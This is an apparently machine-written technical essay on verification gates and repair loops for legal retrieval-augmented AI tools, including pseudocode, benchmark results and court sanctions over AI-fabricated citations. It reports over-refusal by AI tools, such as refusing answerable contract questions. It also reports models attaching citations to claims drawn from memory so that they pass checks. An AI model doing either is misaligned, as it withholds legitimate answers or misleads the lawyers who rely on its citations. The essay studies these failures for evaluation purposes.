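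Their results show why the field matters. They measured how often a judge scores a grounded answer higher than an ungrounded one, where guessing would achieve 50%. GPT-4o scored 78% on 1,200 answers from 12 datasets, but only 62% on the 100 answers about legal contracts. GPT-4.1 nano scored 60% overall, although its output was always in the right format and included plausible explanations. Both models are old, but a provider still can't infer a judge's accuracy from how convincing its reports look.

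The provider of a legal tool can reasonably start by blocking answers with invalid citations, sending doubtful material claims to review, and showing the other flags as advice. Once the verifier has done well on labeled examples from the relevant area of law, the provider can let it block material claims too. How many false alarms to accept depends on how much harm a missed error could do.

### Failing closed

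A gate also needs a rule for when the check itself fails, for example because the verifier times out, returns an unreadable verdict or cannot open a source. A gate that fails closed withholds the answer or marks it as failed, while one that fails open releases it as if it had passed. An assistant such as EscavAI would fail open if it never compared an answer's claims with the official text but released the answer without a warning.

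An every-claim rule can accidentally release an unchecked answer if the program that splits the draft into claims finds none, because no claim has then failed. Zeloni and colleagues prevent this by marking a case with no results "not evaluable", which never counts as a pass. They also treat an invalid score from the judge as a failure and send the case to a person, because converting the score to the nearest valid number could turn a broken check into a pass. Similarly, *LabourCrew* rejects every claim if no threshold keeps the expected error rate below the target.

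Failing closed can also reduce wrong verdicts. *CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for legal claims that people make aloud during traffic stops. A small language model restates the claim, picks one of five retrieved rules, quotes the deciding words and indicates whether the claim matches the rule. Ordinary code then converts this output into a verdict of supported, contradicted or not covered. If the model picks no rule, the verdict is always "not covered".

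The researchers wrote 141 test claims about Florida and Texas traffic law. The model called a true claim false, or a false one true, 13 times when it gave its verdict directly and five times when it used the stepwise method. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 78.7% for direct verdicts and 80.1% for the stepwise method. Most of the stepwise method's other errors were claims it wrongly labeled "not covered" (23 claims, including 16 of the 59 false ones).

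Whether "not covered" is a safe verdict depends on how it is used. *CLAIMGATE* is designed not to flag a claim when the check is uncertain, so a driver or police officer who takes the lack of a flag as approval could rely on one of those 16 false claims. In a legal research tool, the gate should treat "not covered" as a failed check and hold the claim or mark it as unverified.

The product also has to show the user that a draft failed the gate. When *GANDR* fails closed, it returns the last draft with a field recording that the draft did not pass. If the product displays the draft without that field, it looks like an ordinary answer to the user.

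## Retrieving again, rewriting or refusing after a failed check

When the gate holds back an answer, the next step should depend on why the check failed. A new search won't help if the model misread a passage it already had, and a rewrite can't supply a statute the system never retrieved. The table lists the main causes, with examples based on the landlord's question about the deposit.

| Cause | How to recognize it | Example | Route |
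|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | No retrieved passage addresses the claim | The two-year limit on lawsuits | Search again, then rewrite |
| Misread passage | A retrieved passage on the same point contradicts the claim | The triple penalty | Rewrite from the same passage |
| Bad citation | A retrieved passage supports the claim, but the citation points elsewhere | "Section 41" for section 14 | Repair the citation only |
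| Missing fact | The answer depends on something only the user knows | A question that omits the date the lease ended | Ask the user |
| Question beyond the corpus | New searches find nothing relevant | A city ordinance, when the tool holds only state law | Refuse or escalate |

### Finding the cause

Verifiers are not very good at identifying the cause of a failure. *GANDR*'s audit, for example, matched the annotators' choice among four labels for fewer than half of the claims. *Where Does Legal AI Fail?* (Kim and Lee, 2025) compared model answers to 1,039 questions from Korean citizens with replies by government experts. About 72% of the causes recorded for GPT-4o's errors were misinterpretation and 27% were wrong retrieval.

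However, GPT-4o assigned these causes, and its prompt included the question and the two answers but not the retrieved passages. For 52% to 56% of the questions, the top 200 search results contained none of the provisions the expert had cited. Missing evidence therefore probably caused more of the errors than GPT-4o's classification suggests.

The opposite mistake is to blame retrieval when the system already has the evidence. The traffic-law checker that Forcha and colleagues built wrongly labeled 23 claims "not covered", but only 13 of these errors followed a failure to retrieve the right rule. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes 33 general claims that a checker left undecided even though it had retrieved all the necessary evidence. In 18 of these cases, the judging model had reached a verdict but a validation rule overrode it, which another search would not have fixed.

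A sensible first step is to look again at the passages the system already has. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tried this with 14 models that answered clinical questions from guidelines. When a model's quotations supported only part of a claim, a second model looked for the missing support in the sections the first had read. It found a passage for 2,453 of 2,607 claims (94%). A program confirmed that these passages were genuine but not that they supported the claims, so the share of claims with full support may be lower.

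### The loop in pseudocode

This loop allows two repairs after the first draft:

```
passages = search(question)
draft    = write(question, passages)
repairs  = 0

while true:
    report = verify(question, draft, passages)

    if report is incomplete:         return escalate(draft, report)
    if gate(report) is "release":    return draft
    if repairs == 2 or time is up:   return refuse_or_escalate(report)

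    for each failed claim in report:
        if cause is "missing fact":
            return ask_user(claim)
        if cause is "bad citation":
            draft = repair_citation(draft, claim, passages)
        if cause is "misread passage":
            draft = rewrite(draft, claim, passages)
        if cause is "missing evidence":
            new = search(make_query(claim)) minus passages
            if new is empty:         return refuse_or_escalate(report)
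            passages = passages plus new
            draft = rewrite(draft, claim, new)

    repairs = repairs + 1
```

The verifier checks the whole draft after each round because a rewrite can introduce an error into a sentence that had passed. The search ignores passages the system already has, so the loop ends when a reworded query finds nothing new.

A limit of two repairs is reasonable, and both *Falkor-IRAC* and EscavAI use it. This limit allows three searches for any one point, including the first. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, accuracy leveled off after about three searches.

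### Turning a failed claim into a query

A claim that fails the check can be a better search query than the user's question because the draft often uses the statute's vocabulary. In an example from Chinese law in *Legal-DC*, a user asks whether buying a micro-drone requires real-name registration. The retriever focused on "purchase" and returned a rule about buying chemicals. The relevant article requires the *owners* of civilian drones to register and doesn't mention purchases. The model's answer, apparently from memory, used almost the same words, so searching for that answer would probably have found the article.

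The query should leave out any detail that is in doubt. Take the landlord's unsupported claim, "The tenant then has two years to sue." A search for "tenant two years to sue" favors provisions that mention two years, whatever they are about. The system can build a better query in four steps:

1. Replace vague words, so that "sue" becomes "sue for the return of a deposit".
2. Remove the disputed figure, "two years".
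3. Add the terms a statute would use, such as "limitation period" and "action".
4. Restrict the search to the right state and to the law in force when the landlord missed the deadline.

The query is now "limitation period for a tenant's action to recover a deposit". The date restriction should be a filter on the search, because a date in the query text does not exclude old versions. When Prior and colleagues removed their date filter, accuracy on German law dropped substantially.

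Suppose the search finds section 8 of a limitations act, which gives tenants three years "subject to section 11". The system should also retrieve section 11, which may contain an exception. In LabourCrew, the Bangladeshi labor law system, the auditor can request this directly by naming the provision to start from, the kind of link to follow (such as a cross-reference or a proviso, a clause that qualifies a rule) and how many links to follow. Faria and colleagues also run each query separately, because a combined query tends to miss provisions when a question involves two concepts.

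If section 11 doesn't change the result, the model rewrites the sentence as "The tenant then has three years to sue", citing section 8, and the verifier checks the draft again.

### Three earlier methods

Corrective RAG checks retrieved passages before the model writes a draft. In *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a small model scores how relevant each passage is to the question. If at least one passage scores high enough, the system keeps the results and removes irrelevant parts. If every passage scores very low, it discards them all and searches the web. Otherwise, it combines the retrieved passages with web results.

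Yalavarthi (2026) rebuilt the system with free components in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*. The rebuilt version raised accuracy on questions about obscure people and works from 51.4% to 54.4%. Yalavarthi's analysis of nine examples suggests that the scoring model mostly matches names. Its scores were inconclusive for 88.3% of science questions, which rarely contain names. Many questions about statutes don't contain names either, so developers of a legal tool would probably need to retrain the scoring model.

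In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to judge, as it writes each sentence, whether it needs to search, whether each retrieved passage is relevant and whether the passage supports the sentence. The system writes a version of the sentence from each passage and keeps the one with the best scores. The check is not independent, because the same model writes and judges the text.

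In Chain-of-Verification, a model turns the claims in its finished draft into questions, answers them and revises the draft. The original version, described by Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, did not use retrieval. On questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", 17% of the names in the original lists were correct. This rose to 29% when the model could see its draft while answering the check questions, and to 36% when it could not. Hiding the draft helped because models tend to repeat errors they can see. But the average number of correct names per list fell from 0.59 to 0.38, so much of the improvement came from deleting names. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a new search whenever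 the answer to a check question scores too low.

### Does the loop itself help?

LegRAG, the system that *Legal-DC* introduced in March 2026, finds 20 passages, reranks them and gives the best five to the model. If an answer fails the check, LegRAG can send it back to the reranking step for "supplementary retrieval" or to the model for a rewrite. As the paper defines it, reranking only selects from the original 20 passages, so this step could not find a provision that the first search missed. The paper gives no retry limit.

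Turning on the loop improved every reported score. With Qwen3-max, the strongest of the three models, retrieval recall rose from 78.0% to 86.3%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 3.5 to 3.9 points depending on the model.

This comparison does not isolate the cause of the improvement because it has no version with only the new retrieval, only the rewrite, or a second attempt without the verifier's findings. The higher recall suggests that better retrieval explains part of the gain. The comparison also leaves out the paper's own score for legal accuracy and the number of answers that got worse.

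LegRAG's main results, which put it ahead of three other systems, may come from a version without the loop. Its scores with Qwen3-max are identical to those reported for the version without the loop on six of seven measures.

*VeriFin* (2026), which checks financial claims, has a better design for testing a loop of checking and revising. After a failed check, the model receives either a generic request to revise or the verifier's specific reason for the failure. Comparing the first revisions from the two groups shows whether the reason helps. The study also counts successes within three guided attempts, but that figure isn't comparable with the success rate after a single generic retry.

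*Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* isolates the effect of rewriting by scoring the same answers before and after correction. Its system rewrites a claim only once, if the cited article was not among the retrieved passages or contradicts the claim. It does not rewrite claims that missed a condition or exception, because a rewrite without a supporting passage could introduce a new error.

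On 231 questions, correction reliably improved only the citation score, by 0.022 to 0.034 on a 0-to-1 scale for the systems that answered in English. Depending on the system, 14% to 46% of corrected answers scored lower overall than before. These automatic scores are doubtful because answers that scored higher for support tended to get lower human ratings for factual grounding.

One correction that the paper presents as successful was probably wrong. A user asked whether the wage for a new job must reach some percentage of the old wage, and the draft answered "at least 85% of the wage for the old job". The verifier found that this contradicted the cited rule on probation, and the system changed the answer to 85% of the wage for the job performed during probation. The probation rule is in article 26 of Vietnam's Labour Code, but article 29 does require at least 85% of the old wage when an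 employer moves an employee to different work.

The draft had probably cited the wrong article for a correct statement, so it needed a new citation. A system should therefore check that a passage governs the user's question before rewriting a claim that the passage contradicts.

### One rewrite from the same evidence

*CiteGuard-RAG* (Barua, Hong and colleagues, September 2026) describes a simpler system. It retrieves eight passages and gives up to four to the model. If the draft fails the check, the model rewrites it once from the same passages, using feedback from the check. The system never searches again, and it refuses to answer if the second draft also fails.

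A sentence passes if it cites a retrieved passage and either at least 10% of its distinct words appear in that passage or the embeddings of the sentence and passage have a similarity of at least 0.40. These thresholds are very low. For example, "If you are late, you owe the tenant three times the amount withheld" shares four of its 11 distinct words (36%) with section 14, so its claim of a triple penalty would pass.

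Barua and colleagues tested the system on 150 questions about US housing law and on two outside datasets. PrivacyQA has questions about privacy policies, and the task in CUAD is to find particular clauses in contracts. The table shows the results in percent.

| Measure | Housing law | PrivacyQA | CUAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| Relevant text retrieved | 99.1 | 93.4 | 100 |
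| Accuracy | 98.3 | 68.5 | 54.0 |
| Answerable questions refused | 1.8 | 18.7 | 56.0 |
| Unanswerable questions refused | 96.4 | 76.5 | 92.0 |
| Hallucination, broad measure | 0.0 | 22.0 | 26.0 |
| Hallucination, unsupported claims only | – | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Drafts sent for rewriting | 0.9 | 30.0 | 28.0 |

On CUAD, the system refused 56% of the questions it could have answered, even though it retrieved the relevant text every time, so searching again would not have helped. Barua and colleagues attribute the refusals to the difference between extracting a clause and answering an ordinary question.

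Judging by the reported percentages, half of the 50 CUAD questions were probably answerable. If so, the system wrongly refused 14 of those 25. If the 54% accuracy counts correct refusals, a system that refused every question would have scored 50%.

The 0% hallucination rate for PrivacyQA means that the system's own checks found no unsupported claims in the final answers. The 22% rate also counts answers that were incorrect, claimed too much or disagreed with the benchmark. Some of these may be acceptable, because the benchmark's reference texts are long policy segments that a short, correct answer may not match. Others were failures, such as answering when the policy did not contain enough information.

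Barua and colleagues also ran the housing test without validation. Accuracy fell from 98.3% to 8.7%, and valid citations from 98.3% to 12.3%, although retrieval stayed the same. They conclude that validation is the main control on unsupported answers.

That conclusion is too strong. The accuracy score requires answers to be grounded, and the evaluation uses the same kinds of citation and similarity checks as the validator, so the comparison partly measures whether answers meet the validator's own criteria. Validation also sent only 0.9% of drafts for rewriting, so removing that step alone could not have made about 90% of the answers fail. Either the prompt or citation format also changed, or the scoring depended on the validator's output. A fair test would give the same drafts, with and without validation, to lawyers who didn't know which version they were reading.

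### When to refuse

Some systems base refusal on the search results. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a system for tax documents that refuses if the best passage's similarity to the question is below a threshold. This is fast and can stop questions clearly outside the corpus. But a passage can be on the right topic without answering the question, so the draft still needs a check.

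The reverse error is to refuse when the passage contains the answer. In an example from *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), the question is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the defendant. According to the passage, the court *may* excuse a juror who can't be impartial. One model refused because the context was "insufficient", but a better answer was that the passage allows but doesn't require the judge to excuse the juror. The researchers also removed the relevant passages from some questions, and for those they preferred a refusal to any substantive answer. A provider can use examples of both kinds to test whether its tool refuses only when it should.

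If the user left out a fact, the tool should ask for it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a study in which models instead filled in missing details and answered 41.1% of the time. People without lawyers are especially likely to omit facts because they may not know which ones matter.

A tool can refuse part of an answer and still give the rest. If the landlord's tool finds no time limit for lawsuits, it can give the deadline and the penalty, then state that it found no such limit in the state statutes it searched. This is more useful than CiteGuard-RAG's standard message that the document lacks sufficient information, because the landlord knows what is still missing. If the missing claim is the main answer or a possible exception to it, the tool should withhold the whole answer or escalate it.

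### How repair goes wrong

Requesting more results is a poor remedy when the first search misses relevant provisions. With the hybrid retriever in Kim and Lee's study, the top 50 results included at least one relevant provision for 38% of questions, and extending the list to 200 raised this only to 48%. Citizens described their problems in everyday words, while the statutes used technical terms. Rewriting the query in legal language or searching another collection is more likely to help.

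Agents also tend to repeat failed searches, as GPT-5 did when it checked citations. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, forbids repeating an identical tool call. After two failed statute lookups on an issue, the agent must search the web or finish. In a legal tool, any web source would need the same checks on authority and date as the original passages.

Extra passages can mislead the model. In another example from *Legal-DC*, a user asked who is responsible for drafting model contracts. The system retrieved the correct article, which gives the task to market regulators at provincial level or above. It also retrieved a rule for second-hand car sales that names a national department, and the model gave that department as the answer. The loop above reduces this risk by rewriting each claim using only the passages retrieved for that claim.

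Kim and Lee go further, arguing that better retrieval coverage can make answers worse. Their evidence is weak. Greater coverage had a statistically significant negative effect on correctness in only two of their 12 configurations. The model also received 20 passages in every configuration, so the study did not test the effect of adding more. Better passage ranking helped more consistently, at least for GPT-4o.

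The most serious risk is that the model keeps an unsupported claim and adds a citation to pass the check. *SoK* warns that this can happen when a system requires a citation in a fixed format. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested a related problem by changing a fact in every retrieved passage, so that a claim with the original value must have come from the model's memory. It then used an entailment model to separate these claims from those based on the passages. On answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the entailment model did little better than chance and gave claims from memory higher support scores, on average, than claims based on the passages.

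The paper argues that the cause is how models choose citations rather than a weak verifier, but its figures suggest a simple remedy. The cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 claims the models made from memory and for 96.5% of those based on the passages. A program that searched the cited passage for the value would therefore have caught all 35 and wrongly flagged only 3.5% of the others. This check works for dates, amounts and names, but not for a legal conclusion that the passage states in different words. The rewriting prompt should also let the model delete a claim, so that it can comply without finding a citation.

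### Delay and cost

Each repair adds at least one more draft and one more check. If a share $f$ of drafts fails in each round, a loop with two repairs needs an average of

$$1+f+f^2$$

drafts per question. At CiteGuard-RAG's 30% rate on PrivacyQA, that is 1.39 drafts. If 90% fail, as they might with a strict gate and a noisy verifier, the average is 2.71. Averages hide the longest delays, because a user whose answer needs both repairs waits for three drafts and three checks.

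LabourCrew took about 20 seconds to answer a simple factual question and 31 seconds to answer a hypothetical one. The average number of rounds rose from 1.00 to 1.18, so extra rounds probably explain only part of the difference. The system has 11 agents, several of which must run in sequence even when nothing fails.

More searches don't necessarily produce better answers. *Legal-R1* (2026) trained a model to choose between searching statutes, searching precedents and stopping. On a set of Chinese legal tasks, it averaged 2.33 turns and 10,862 tokens per question and scored 60.3. A competing search agent averaged 4.35 turns and 37,226 tokens and scored 56.0. The two models had different training, so the number of searches may not explain the gap. *LegalMALR* (2026), which rewords questions to search Chinese statutes, averaged 2.01 searches and never ran more than four.

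A provider can reduce the delay by repairing citations with ordinary code and running the searches for separate claims at the same time. It should also set a time limit for the whole loop, and the gate should block any answer that has not passed by then.

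## Sending an answer to a lawyer

If repair does not fix a draft, the tool can refuse to answer or escalate the draft to a person. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Law*, which now covers research through July 2026, say every legal AI system should have explicit rules for escalation. They propose human review as a requirement and do not claim that all existing systems have it.

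A lawyer can settle questions that a verifier can't, such as whether a client's facts fit a rule. The lawyer's review only works if they open the sources, and US judges have recently sanctioned lawyers who signed AI-assisted filings without doing so.

### Who can review the answer

An answer can go to a lawyer who works for the tool's provider, to the lawyer who asked the question, or to a member of the public with a warning attached. The table compares what each recipient usually has.

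| | Provider's lawyer, before delivery | Lawyer who asked | Member of the public, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal skill | Yes, if hired for the right jurisdiction and subject | Usually, but may be new to the area | No |
| Databases | The provider's own, perhaps not a rival's citator | The firm's subscriptions | Free sites |
| Time | Paid to review, but the user has to wait | Often short before a deadline | Varies, and may not know the deadline |
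| Permission to see client facts | Needs a contract and sometimes the client's consent | Already has it | Has only their own facts |

Review by the provider can stop an error before it reaches the customer. But the provider's lawyer usually sees only the question, and can't tell whether it left out an important fact. A question can also reveal confidential information, such as who the client is or what the client plans to do. US ethics rules generally require a client's consent, express or implied, before a lawyer shares such information. A provider that uses human reviewers should therefore tell customers about them before they type their first question, and let them turn human review off.

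The lawyer who asked the question has the client's file and permission to use it, so they are the natural reviewer for most legal research tools if they have time to check the answer. But they may want a particular answer, which makes it harder for them to judge a draft that gives it.

If a user without a lawyer only gets a warning, nobody with legal training reviews the answer, so the warning isn't really escalation. The user may not check the answer either. In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) had 24 people explore two AI bills they knew little about, using a tool whose numbered citations opened the supporting passage. They treated the citations as a sign that the answers were grounded but rarely opened them.

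Warnings beside individual references, like those EscavAI shows its users, are more useful to a lawyer who knows where else to search. If the landlord has no lawyer and the tool can't confirm the time limit for lawsuits, it should leave out the limit and tell the landlord to ask a lawyer or legal aid office about it. A provider that wants to pass questions from the public to such an office itself needs an arrangement with the office and each user's permission.

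### The duty to check

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Good faith is not enough, because courts ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done. Kearney (2026), in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.COM Inc*, quotes an appeals court's view that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on.

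Rule 11 covers court filings, while ethics rules also cover advice to clients. The American Bar Association (ABA) applied its model ethics rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Under that opinion, the amount of checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. A tool built for legal work may need less checking if the lawyer's experience with it gives good reason to trust it. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool's contract summaries on a sample does not always have to read every contract in a large set.

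The opinion also requires law firm managers to set clear policies on AI and make sure staff are trained. It is guidance, and state authorities can be stricter. The ethics committee in Texas advises lawyers to "always verify the accuracy of any responses" from a generative AI tool.

The English High Court set out a similar duty in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using those results to advise a client or address a court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. In a case the judges heard alongside *Ayinde*, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research.

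US rulings in 2026 have mostly applied existing duties to AI use. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc* (August 2026), Judge Choe-Groves quotes a federal appeals court's statement from earlier that year that litigants using AI "must still strictly adhere to all rules of professional conduct". The federal judiciary's February 2026 guidance on AI has a section on accountability and the need for verification.

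Some judges go further and restrict AI itself. A standing order by Boyko, a federal judge in Ohio, bans AI in preparing any filing but exempts information from legal search engines such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. Both now offer tools that write answers, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers those answers. A lawyer in that court should ask before using these tools.

### Does a "verified" mark change the duty?

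A lawyer who copies a legal research tool's answer into a brief almost certainly still has to read the cited authorities, even if the tool marks every citation "verified". In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware state court order, Will (2026) wrote that counsel cannot meet this duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court in North Carolina held a lawyer responsible for the authorities in his brief "regardless of how they came to appear" there.

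These statements concern AI in general, not a separate verifier that has approved a draft. A closer comparison is *Lifetime Well*, where the lead lawyer argued that she had acted reasonably because she had asked her law clerk to double-check every citation and the clerk had assured her that he or she had done so. Kearney rejected the argument. It is hard to see why a verifier's approval should count for more than the clerk's assurance.

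The best argument for giving the mark some weight, drawn from Opinion 512, is that a lawyer who has tested a verifier has better grounds to trust it. The argument makes sense for internal work, such as deciding which of 200 contracts to read closely first, but it doesn't justify filing a brief that cites cases nobody has read. The mark might still reduce a sanction, because judges consider each lawyer's degree of fault, but a lawyer would be unwise to count on that.

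The word "verified" is also too vague. It could mean that the case exists, that the quotation matches, that the passage supports the claim or that the case is still good law. A label such as "Case found and quotation matched on 5 December. Later history not checked." would be more accurate, and the lawyer would know what work remains.

### Review in name only

*Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a decision of the federal court in Kansas, shows how several lawyers can sign a brief without any of them checking it. Five lawyers signed two briefs in a patent case. The main drafter had used ChatGPT, a general chatbot, to find supporting cases. In one prompt, he asked it to write an order denying the other side's motion as if it were a judge.

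The court listed eleven problems in one of the briefs. The brief cited one case that did not exist, and several of its quotations did not appear in the real cases it cited for them. It also cited *Liquid Dynamics* to show that courts may admit expert testimony based on a partly incorrect reading of a patent, but the appeals court in that case had upheld the exclusion of such testimony.

The drafter did not tell the other lawyers that he had used AI. Local counsel, the Kansas lawyer who had to sign and file for his out-of-state colleagues, received the drafts on the day they were due. He read them in full but did not check the citations because nothing in them caught his attention. Earlier in the same case, he had noticed and corrected an incomplete citation. Reading a draft can reveal that kind of error, but AI-generated citations are usually complete and seem to fit the argument, so nothing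 prompts the reader to check them.

Two other lawyers signed the briefs without reading them, and one of the two was abroad on vacation when the briefs were filed. A junior lawyer made small edits, but his seniors had not asked him to check the law. The court found that all five lawyers had violated Rule 11. It fined the drafter $5,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case. It fined the two who had not read the briefs $3,000 each. It also sanctioned local counsel but imposed no further penalty on the junior lawyer.

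The two lawyers who had not read the briefs worked at a firm that had banned AI, but the ban did not cover the drafter, who worked elsewhere. The Kansas court noted that a ban without training, enforcement or a way to verify citations gives little assurance. It ordered the firm's managing member to adopt procedures to ensure that the legal authority in the firm's filings is accurate.

Late delivery also came up in a Delaware federal case from November 2026. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules after AI-generated authorities appeared in a brief. Local counsel, one of the three, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two but not on him. The late delivery may have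 helped him avoid the penalty, but the judge still found that he had broken the rules. The news summary doesn't identify the AI tool, so the case shouldn't be counted as a failure of legal RAG.

In *Lifetime Well*, the lead lawyer told the court that her law clerk had mainly used two LexisNexis legal research products, Lexis+ AI and Protégé. The court found at least eight faulty citations, including inaccurate quotations and authorities that did not support the points they were cited for. It did not determine whether the LexisNexis tools had produced these errors, and the clerk may have used other software.

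When the court demanded an explanation, the lead lawyer asked the clerk to explain each citation and ran the explanations through AI detectors. Her response still did not show that she had read the cases. Kearney ordered her to pay $4,000 of her own money. Local counsel had also signed without reading the cases, and the judge reminded him that "Local counsel is not a rubber stamp." He avoided a fine because he had accepted responsibility and changed his practice, but he had to send the decision to a local lawyers' association as a lesson for its members.

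A lawyer may not properly check citations even after a judge asks about them directly. Failla, a federal judge in Manhattan, describes a lawyer who had to explain the false citations in his brief and responded with a document that contained another false citation.

### What the reviewer needs

These cases suggest what a tool should send along with an escalated answer. Suppose the landlord's tool has found the three-year limit in section 8 of the limitations act, but section 8 is "subject to section 11" and section 11 is missing from the document store. The tool sends the draft to the landlord's lawyer with this record:

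| Item | What the lawyer sees |
|---|---|
| Question | The landlord's full question, including the date the lease ended |
| Disputed claim | "The tenant then has three years to sue." |
| Cited passage | The full text of section 8, with a link and the dates it was in force |
| Verifier's reason | Section 8 gives three years, but section 11 may change this |
| Searches | Each query, the collections searched and the date of the search |
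| Not checked | Section 11, court decisions and city ordinances |
| Deadline | When the landlord needs the answer |

The lawyer can see from this record that the next step is to open section 11. With only a message such as "low confidence, please review", they would have to repeat the tool's work. The record should come with the whole draft and a note that AI wrote the draft, because the co-counsel in Kansas signed a brief without knowing that AI had written it.

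Without the "not checked" line, a lawyer may assume that the tool checked everything it did not flag. The line should list any citation the parser could not read and any check that timed out.

The reviewing lawyer should receive the sources with the draft. After the sanctions proceedings in *Lifetime Well* began, local counsel agreed with the New York firm that he would receive every filing at least 48 hours before its deadline, with a table of authorities and a copy of each authority. A research tool can attach the same material automatically. It can also prompt for the filing date and send the draft early enough for the lawyer to read it.

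The reviewer's decision needs a record too. The Kansas drafter told the court that he had meant to check the citations and may have believed he already had. For each claim, the tool could record who opened which source, when, and what they decided. The reviewer's choices should include "could not determine", because a reviewer who can only approve or reject may approve a claim they are unsure about.

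The order in *Leiske* is a good guide to what such a log should contain. Will required the lawyer to explain who had entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief and what instructions he gave the paralegal. He also had to say which databases were used for checking, whether a lawyer had verified the cited text and whether the paralegal's corrections had reached the final version. A tool can avoid that last problem by attaching each approval to the exact text the reviewer read. If anyone changes the text later, the approval should lapse.

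### Flagged claims or the whole answer?

Reviewing only the claims that the verifier flagged is quicker, but the reviewer will miss any faulty claim that the verifier passed and any exception that the draft left out.

*Disruptive Resources* describes another kind of error that a citation check would miss. A patent lawyer used Strongsuit, an AI system, to outline a brief and find supporting testimony, then prompted it to write a first draft. He edited the draft by jumping from section to section and overlooked a page that proposed a different definition of a patent term from the one his client had been arguing for.

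The definition conflicted with the client's position, so only someone who knew that position was likely to notice. The lawyer admitted he had never done a final review of the whole brief. His opponents had already responded to the mistaken arguments, and both sides had to remove parts of their briefs. Choe-Groves warned but did not sanction him, partly because he had disclosed the mistake quickly.

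A reviewer who confirms one error should check the rest of the answer, even if the verifier flagged nothing else. In *Lifetime Well*, opposing counsel pointed out that one quotation did not exist. The lead lawyer did not check the other citations and filed another brief a week later. The court found at least eight problems, only one of which opposing counsel had reported, despite having good reason to look for mistakes.

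In *Leiske*, the lawyer filed a correction the day after his opponents reported fabricated quotations in his brief. He deleted the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. For instance, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that people who manage a company's affairs almost always share its financial interests. That decision concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain this idea.

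Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* reports that the court eventually penalized the lawyer but not his firm. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, adds that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. His knowledge of AI's weaknesses evidently did not lead him to check the citations himself.

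For most answers, the reviewer can reasonably read the whole draft once, then check the flagged claims and every claim the conclusion depends on. If any of these is wrong, the reviewer should check everything. For a court filing, the lawyer has to read every cited authority, whether or not the verifier flagged it, so the flags only help the lawyer decide where to start.

### How often reviewers miss errors

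Few experiments have tested how lawyers respond to a verifier's verdicts. In their comparison of representative legal AI studies, Sun and colleagues describe the 2024 audit of commercial research tools as "not a controlled user study", because it tested the products rather than the people using them.

Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with a RAG tool, with a reasoning model or without AI. Work done with the RAG tool contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while the reasoning model introduced some. The study measured the finished work, so it does not show how often students would have accepted a wrong verdict from a verifier.

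Evidence from medicine suggests that even experts often accept wrong verdicts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

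If lawyers respond in a similar way, a "supported" label would make them less likely to notice that a passage does not support the claim. The tool could reduce this risk by showing the verifier's verdict only after the lawyer has read the claim and the passage and recorded a view. This would take longer, so it may be worth doing only for the most important claims.

A few correct results can also create too much trust in the rest. In *Teletor Cojom v. Roblen, LLC* (2025), a federal case in Connecticut, a lawyer used Descrybe.AI, a legal research tool he had paid for. He recognized some of the cases it cited, which gave him "a false sense of confidence" in the others. He checked none of them, and the court could not find three of them. The court had to catch the problem itself because the opposing party had no lawyer, and it fined him $500.

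Reviewers may also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. Reading a case is very different from scanning an image, so these rates don't apply to legal review. But lawyers face a similar problem, since most citations from a good tool are correct, and someone who has checked fifty correct ones may give the next one less attention. A firm could test for this by planting errors in practice answers and counting how many its reviewers catch.

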